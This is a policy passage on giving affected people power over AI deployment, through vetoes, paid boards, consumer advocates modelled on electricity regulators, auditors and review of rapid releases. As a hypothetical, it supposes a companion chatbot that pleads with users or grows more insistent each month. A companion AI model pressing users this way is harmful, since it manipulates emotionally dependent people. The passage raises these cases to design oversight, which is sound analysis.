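*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving some affected people binding power, through bodies that could veto the transfer or deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. In decisions about surveillance systems, civil rights advocates and people from the watched communities would have as much power as technical experts. The veto would not cover research itself or its publication, and it could be appealed.

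Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the need for a veto with a simple model. It divides responsibility among *n* actors and multiplies the chance that they coordinate by α for each additional actor, so the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, that share is about 13%. The model cannot show that a veto works, because it assumes that a veto raises the share to 100%. The researchers acknowledge the risk of capture and call for studies of real veto decisions.

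A veto may suit military targeting better than a companion chatbot. People a weapon might target gain little from its use, but many companion users would want the feature a veto removed. A power to refer disputes to an arbiter lets both sides make their case.

Paid steering groups, which would help to shape a product throughout its development, have less detailed support. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), comes close by arguing that companies should share power with affected people instead of just consulting them. Its main example is an enforceable agreement in which a data centre's developer might promise neighbours environmental protections or local jobs. Neighbours can negotiate because they live in one place and may be able to delay construction. IHRB warns that these agreements depend on a community's bargaining power. A chatbot's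 users are scattered and have little to bargain with unless the law gives their group a right such as referral to the arbiter.

Members also become partly dependent on the company if it pays them. In the invented release, the law could set the amount and stop the company from ending payments during a member's term, much as German law protects the wages of works council members.

### What electricity advocates achieved

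Even a paid board would be at a disadvantage against the company's lawyers and scientists. American states dealt with a similar imbalance in electricity pricing by creating consumer advocates, public offices that argue for customers when power companies want to raise prices. Nobody seems to have drawn up a detailed plan for an AI equivalent, but researchers have measured the electricity advocates' effect on prices.

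A power company that wants higher prices applies to a state commission, which decides how much profit shareholders may earn and how to divide costs among households and businesses. The advocate receives all the evidence the company files, can call expert witnesses, and can appeal to the courts. The commission must base its decision on the evidence, so it cannot simply ignore the advocate. In 2006, for example, an Illinois company asked for an 11% return on equity. The advocate's expert argued for substantially less, and the commission allowed 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% its own staff recommended.

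*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) examined 1,349 price reviews between 1980 and 2007. States with an advocate allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower on average. This reduced the average company's operating income by 3.7% and saved a household $6.12 a year. Households saved about another $42 a year, or 3.6% of their bills, because commissions shifted costs to business customers. But this larger estimate depends on just three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007.

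States that create advocates may already favour consumers. Fremeth and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between states, and also used the presence of a state ombudsman to predict which states had an advocate. The second method gave a larger effect, 0.83 percentage points, but it is valid only if states with ombudsmen do not favour consumers in other ways that affect prices. The lower estimate of 0.45 points is probably more reliable.

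Companies in states with an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a price review in a given year, perhaps because some of them put off requests they expected to lose. Researchers can detect this kind of influence by comparing many states, but not by reading the minutes of a single board.

The offices were small, averaging 10 to 15 staff and budgets of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. Some states pay for them through a fee on utility bills (NCEP, 2022). An AI levy could be very small. If each of the 67 investigators in the invented example cost $150,000 a year, the total would be about $10 million a year, or one cent per weekly user. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate, whereas DeepMind Health's voluntary panel ended in a reorganisation.

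An electricity advocate's effect on decisions is harder to reproduce in AI. The electricity advocate argues about dollars, but emotional dependence has no agreed unit. An advocate also needs an official who must hear the evidence and give reasons. Character.AI's ombudsman could address a judge, and the advocate in the hypothetical release could address the arbiter, but no American commission holds public hearings before a company releases a frontier model.

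### Users who want opposite things

No board of 24 can speak for a billion people in perhaps 150 countries. A widower may want the companion to message him every morning, while a parent may want the company to ban such messages. A romantic character may seem harmless to users in one country and offensive to users in another.

National boards could deal with settings that the company can vary by country, such as age limits and crisis helplines. Each could also send a member to a global board that considers the model itself. The HIV trials network already combines local boards with a global one. Boards should be able to ask for protections but not for access to other people's chats, because some governments would use a national board to spy on or censor users.

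The global board should also publish disagreements instead of averaging them. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, warn that an average score can hide a model's failures towards a minority. They gave four models 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement among affected groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses fully recognised and handled the problem. The prompts were artificial, so this result does not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use, but it suggests that a board should ask for results by group.

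### Secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private, since publishing security weaknesses or training methods could help criminals or competitors. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), an industry letter about California's chatbot bill, raised concerns about sensitive business information and about whether there were enough AI auditors.

Illinois's earlier text offers a partial solution. It lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on its premises. The developer may remove secrets from the published report but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

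The board can give questions to the auditor, who sees the confidential material and returns an answer the board may discuss publicly. The board therefore does not need the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Keeping the two roles separate would avoid the problem at DeepMind Health, where reviewers could not learn about Alphabet's plans because they had not signed a confidentiality agreement.

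### Releases every few weeks

A six-month process would be unworkable if a company releases a new model every few weeks. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, prefers compulsory disclosure as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. AVERI would audit the organisation instead of each model, according to *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

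In the invented release, the arbiter's terms would automatically apply to later versions. Oakland's privacy commission took this approach when it insisted that any new vendor of a police search engine follow the existing policy. The company would need a full review only if it added something such as a longer memory, a new age group or a reason for the character to contact users.

A company could divide one big change into ten small ones to avoid a review. An AI companion that becomes slightly more insistent every month may also be very different after a year. The auditor should therefore compare the current model with the last version that went through a full review.

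### Benefits lost through delay

Delay also harms people if the feature helps them. Suppose the arbiter postpones the companion for four weeks and then forbids the character to plead with users, a rule that prevents 2,000 cases of serious harm a week. Over a year, the delay prevents 4 × 10,000 cases and the rule prevents 48 × 2,000, for a total of 136,000.

If the feature would also have seriously helped 34,000 people a week, only about one user in 29,000, the help lost over four weeks would cancel out the gain from the delay, counting one case of help as equal to one case of harm. Nobody would know the real number before launch, so the company's claim that a delay would deprive many people of help and the board's claim that the delay is worthwhile both deserve consideration. An arbiter could also limit the loss by delaying only the disputed feature.

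The study of robots in German plants suggests that representation does not always slow adoption, but a robot takes longer to install than a chatbot feature, so the finding may not apply to chatbots.

### Risks that fall on everyone

A frontier model could also help someone make a biological weapon, which would endanger people who have never used the model. An ombudsperson cannot wait for complaints about this risk, and a board of users has no special claim to speak for everyone else. Technical auditors should estimate the risk, and an elected government should decide how much is acceptable, as Oakland's elected council had the final vote on police cameras.

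Affected people still have a reason to take part, because some may be in more danger than others. Hospital workers would be among the first to face an epidemic, and people in poor countries might wait longest for a vaccine while having no vote in the country that approved the model. A publicly funded advocate with a security clearance could raise these concerns in a confidential government review. The advocate should also be able to publish, without revealing secrets, whether officials asked who would bear the risk.
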